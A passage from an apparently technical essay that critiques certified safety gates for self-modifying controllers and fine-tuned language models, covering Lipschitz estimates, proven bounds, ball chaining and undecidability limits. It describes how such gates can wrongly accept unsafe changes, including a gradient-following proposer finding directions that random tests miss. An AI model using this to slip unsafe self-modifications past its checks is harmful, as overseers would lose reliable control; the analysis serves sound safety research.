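Scrivens estimated L = 44.57 by perturbing the controller 300 times, measuring how much the trajectories changed per unit of distance, and multiplying the largest ratio by 2.5. The proof requires an upper limit on L, but the largest ratio in a sample only shows that L is at least that high. *A Proof of the Convergence a Lipschitz Upper Confidence Bound* (2026) makes the same point and constructs a lower confidence bound instead, since an upper one would require sampling every possible input.

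The problem gets worse as the number of parameters grows. Suppose the trajectory is sensitive to only one direction in the 240-dimensional parameter space, and that direction mixes many parameters. A random probe typically has a component of about 1/√240, or 0.065, along that direction, and the best of 250 probes typically reaches about 0.19. The largest measured ratio is therefore about 0.19 times the true L. Multiplying it by 2.5 gives an estimate of only about half of L, which makes the ball's radius about twice what it should be.

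Tests with random mutations would not reveal this mistake, because they also miss the sensitive direction. Every test could pass even though a mutation along that direction would move the robot by up to twice its margin. A proposer that follows a gradient may well find such a direction.

*Global optimization of Lipschitz functions* (2017) shows that the number of samples needed to estimate a Lipschitz constant grows exponentially with the dimension. *Safe Approximate Dynamic Programming Via Kernelized Lipschitz Estimation* (2019) bounds the failure probability by 3 · exp(−κ · N · s^(2n−1)), where N is the number of samples, n is the number of dimensions, s is a tolerance and κ depends on n. With 240 dimensions and s = 1/2, s^(2n−1) is about 10⁻¹⁴⁴, so the bound guarantees nothing for a few hundred samples.

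Scrivens tested 200 random mutations from inside the ball, and all were safe. By the rule of three, at most about 1.5% of such mutations are unsafe, with 95% confidence. This bound is useful for random proposals, but it is the kind of guarantee a learned gate provides and is far weaker than δ = 0.

The number of scenarios matters too. The robot's list contains 100 random pairs of start and target, and Scrivens chose the controller that did best on that list out of 5,000 random ones. By the earlier bound for a finite family, a controller that passes all 100 could still fail on up to 11.5% of new pairs, with 95% confidence. Lowering that figure to 1% would take about 1,150 pairs. If the robot will only face the listed pairs, this uncertainty disappears.

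### Proven bounds on L

A mathematical upper bound on L avoids the estimation problem. Scrivens derives two for the robot controllers. The first uses Grönwall's inequality, which limits how quickly two solutions of a differential equation can move apart. For a controller with 240 parameters, it gives L = 3,227, about 378 times the measured value. The second follows how a small change in the parameters spreads along the controller's trajectory and gives 112, about 13 times the measured value. This second calculation covers only the trajectory of θ₀, so a complete proof also has to limit how much the result can change elsewhere in the ball.

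If the bound is valid, the ball has δ = 0 on its listed scenarios and needs no labelled mutations or probes. No learned gate in the experiments has a comparable guarantee. Scrivens reports such bounds for controllers with up to 17,408 parameters, and all test mutations inside the balls were safe.

The second bound is proven, but it gives a smaller ball than the estimated L. The table compares the two. The last two columns give the noise per parameter at which about half of random mutations fall inside the ball. The values for the proven bound follow from the published margins.

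| Parameters | Estimated L | Proven L | Noise, estimated L | Noise, proven L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 84 | 7.64 | 53.6 | 0.0069 | 0.00098 |
| 240 | 11.2 | 141 | 0.0017 | 0.00013 |
| 2,688 | 9.12 | 1,849 | 0.00067 | 0.0000033 |
| 17,408 | 8.50 | 6,533 | 0.00018 | 0.00000024 |

Scrivens reports that the permitted noise falls roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of parameters, with a fitted exponent of −0.54, but this fit uses the estimated L. With the proven L, the exponent is about −1.5, so the balls with the unconditional guarantee shrink much faster as networks grow. The 500-step run also used an estimated L. With either proven value for a 240-parameter controller, 112 or 141, its ball would have had a radius below 0.003, and practically none of the 500 mutations would have fallen inside.

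Using a single number L for all directions leaves out much of the safe region. Scrivens finds that the safe radius is 37 times as large when only the controller's time constants may change as when the whole network may. Other methods certify a box, with a separate permitted range for every parameter. Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, compute how far a network's outputs can move when each parameter varies within its range, and look for the largest box in which performance stays acceptable. The system can then learn by any method, as long as it moves each parameter back into its range after an update.

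When the requirement concerns a whole distribution of inputs, this guarantee also depends on sample size. For a measure between 0 and 1, such as accuracy, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues subtract a correction of √(ln(1/η)/(2N)) for N test examples and an allowed failure probability η. With 10,000 examples and η = 0.05, the correction is 1.2 percentage points. If the test examples played no part in choosing the box, one test covers every model inside it, so the number of examples doesn't have to grow with the number of updates, as it does for a learned gate on a falling risk schedule. The method's main weakness is that its output ranges become looser with each layer, and in deep networks the early layers may be almost frozen.

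The correction is unnecessary if the designer can list every case that matters. In *SafeAdapt*, Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker (2026) list every state in small grid worlds where some action is unsafe. On a 4 × 4 frozen lake with holes, they trained an agent on one layout and then adapted it to another. After ordinary training on the second layout, the agent chose safe actions in 88% of the first layout's dangerous states, and only 10% of its episodes on that layout were safe. With the certified box, both figures were 100%, and the agent still solved the second layout in every run.

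### Moving from ball to ball

Scrivens chains balls together so that a system can travel further than one radius. The system searches inside the current ball, picks the best controller it finds, has the oracle measure that controller's margin, estimates a new L and repeats the search from there. After ten balls, the 2D robot's score had risen by 10.4% on average. In the run that the paper reports in detail, its margin fell from 0.357 to 0.050 and the radius from 0.050 to 0.007. A simulated arm did better because its margin and radius grew as its reward improved.

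How far chaining can take the system depends on the radii of the balls, although Scrivens describes it as unbounded. If each radius is at most 90% of the one before, the system can never travel further than ten times the first radius. In a version of the arm task with obstacles, the margin shrank from 0.046 to 0.001, and the controller hardly moved over the last four balls.

One of the five runs on that task had 6 false acceptances in 400 checks. A sound gate can't make any, so at least one ball in that run must have had an estimated L that was too low or a margin that was too high. Each new ball adds another chance of such an error. A designer who estimates L therefore has to divide the risk budget among the balls, and in an endless run the later balls would need ever more tests. There are usually far fewer balls than steps, so this takes less testing than certifying a learned gate at every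 step, but only a proven L avoids the extra tests altogether.

### Language models

Scrivens calls the result for language models conditional because it relies on estimated constants. The theory paper tests GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters. Fine-tuning changes a small add-on with 147,456 parameters. "Safe" means that the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, stays below twice its starting value. All 50 random changes inside the ball were safe, but that result alone is consistent with a failure rate of up to about 6%.

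The same experiment casts doubt on the estimate of L. With a margin of 16.31 and L = 0.168, the formula gives a radius of 97, but Scrivens capped it at 2.53. Of 100 changes outside the capped ball, eight were unsafe. Unless all eight also lay outside the ball of radius 97, the estimated L was too low, and that larger ball would have accepted unsafe changes.

In a larger test, Scrivens fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, a model with 7.6 billion parameters, by adjusting about 1.26 million added parameters for 200 steps. The ball accepted 158 steps, and an oracle consisting of ten adversarial prompts approved the other 42. When Scrivens repeated the run with 50 prompts, the ball accepted 151 steps and the oracle rejected 20 of the other 49. The oracle also classified the final model as unsafe, with a score of 0.98.

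According to the paper, the ball's guarantee does not depend on which oracle the designer uses. The final verdict is hard to reconcile with that. Either the training kept changes that the oracle had rejected, or the ball had accepted an unsafe one. The margin of 1.0 used to calculate the radius is also a problem. It appears to be the share of prompts the model passed, which changes in jumps and so has no finite Lipschitz constant. The bound would have to apply to something smoother, such as the probabilities of the model's answers, with a margin in the same units.

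Proposition 3 in the theory paper gives a formula for L in such models. For a network the size of Qwen-7B, it permits a radius of about 0.0001 per layer. That is roughly a hundredth of the radius in the experiment and leaves room for only about two training steps. Even this radius may be too large, because the stated check omits how much later layers amplify a change, which Scrivens includes in the derivation.

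### What Rice's theorem rules out

An impossibility theorem also limits proof-based gates. Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1951 that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) uses this and related theorems to argue that no algorithm can certify the safety of general AI systems infallibly, completely and tractably.

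For any program Q, we can write a new program that runs Q and then performs a forbidden action. The new program is safe exactly when Q never finishes. A gate that accepted every safe program and no unsafe one could therefore be used to tell, for every Q, whether it runs forever, which Alan Turing showed no algorithm can do.

This argument doesn't apply to a gate that rejects whatever it can't prove safe, because such a gate doesn't have to recognise every safe program, and it will always reject some. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, proves that any sound set of rules n bits long fails to certify a safe program of about n bits. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) similarly finds that no fixed verifier can certify all compliant cases above some level of complexity. In simulations with 2.2 million random programs,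 however, Pérez-Acle found that this limit came from programs built to defeat the gate and was not typical of random ones.

A gate can meet the dual conditions without recognising every safe change, as long as a fixed share of safe proposals has proofs it can check. The proposals with such proofs may be trivial, such as changes that don't affect behaviour.

Gumbau Mezquita also concludes that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting safety certificate. This conclusion goes further than the proof, which shows that no algorithm can tell for every system whether its next modification preserves safety. A particular set of modifications can still have a certificate. For example, the controllers in a proven ball behave differently from one another, but all are safe on the listed scenarios.

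Rice's theorem doesn't apply to the simulated robot, because the oracle decides each case by running a fixed number of steps. With a time limit, the safety of any program can be decided this way, but Pérez-Acle proves that a checker that is always correct must use nearly the whole limit on some programs. So for programs in general, a gate much faster than its oracle must make some errors or leave some cases undecided. A sound gate rejects the undecided cases.

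How many safe changes a sound gate accepts depends partly on how good the search for proofs is. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (Kang and Kim, 2026) shows that adding a statistical model to a proof checker doesn't alter which questions are undecidable, however good the model is. But a better model finds more of the proofs that exist, and checking a finished proof takes finitely many steps. If a proposer submitted a safety proof with each change, as in Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a more capable proposer would raise the gate's true positive rate while δ stayed at zero.
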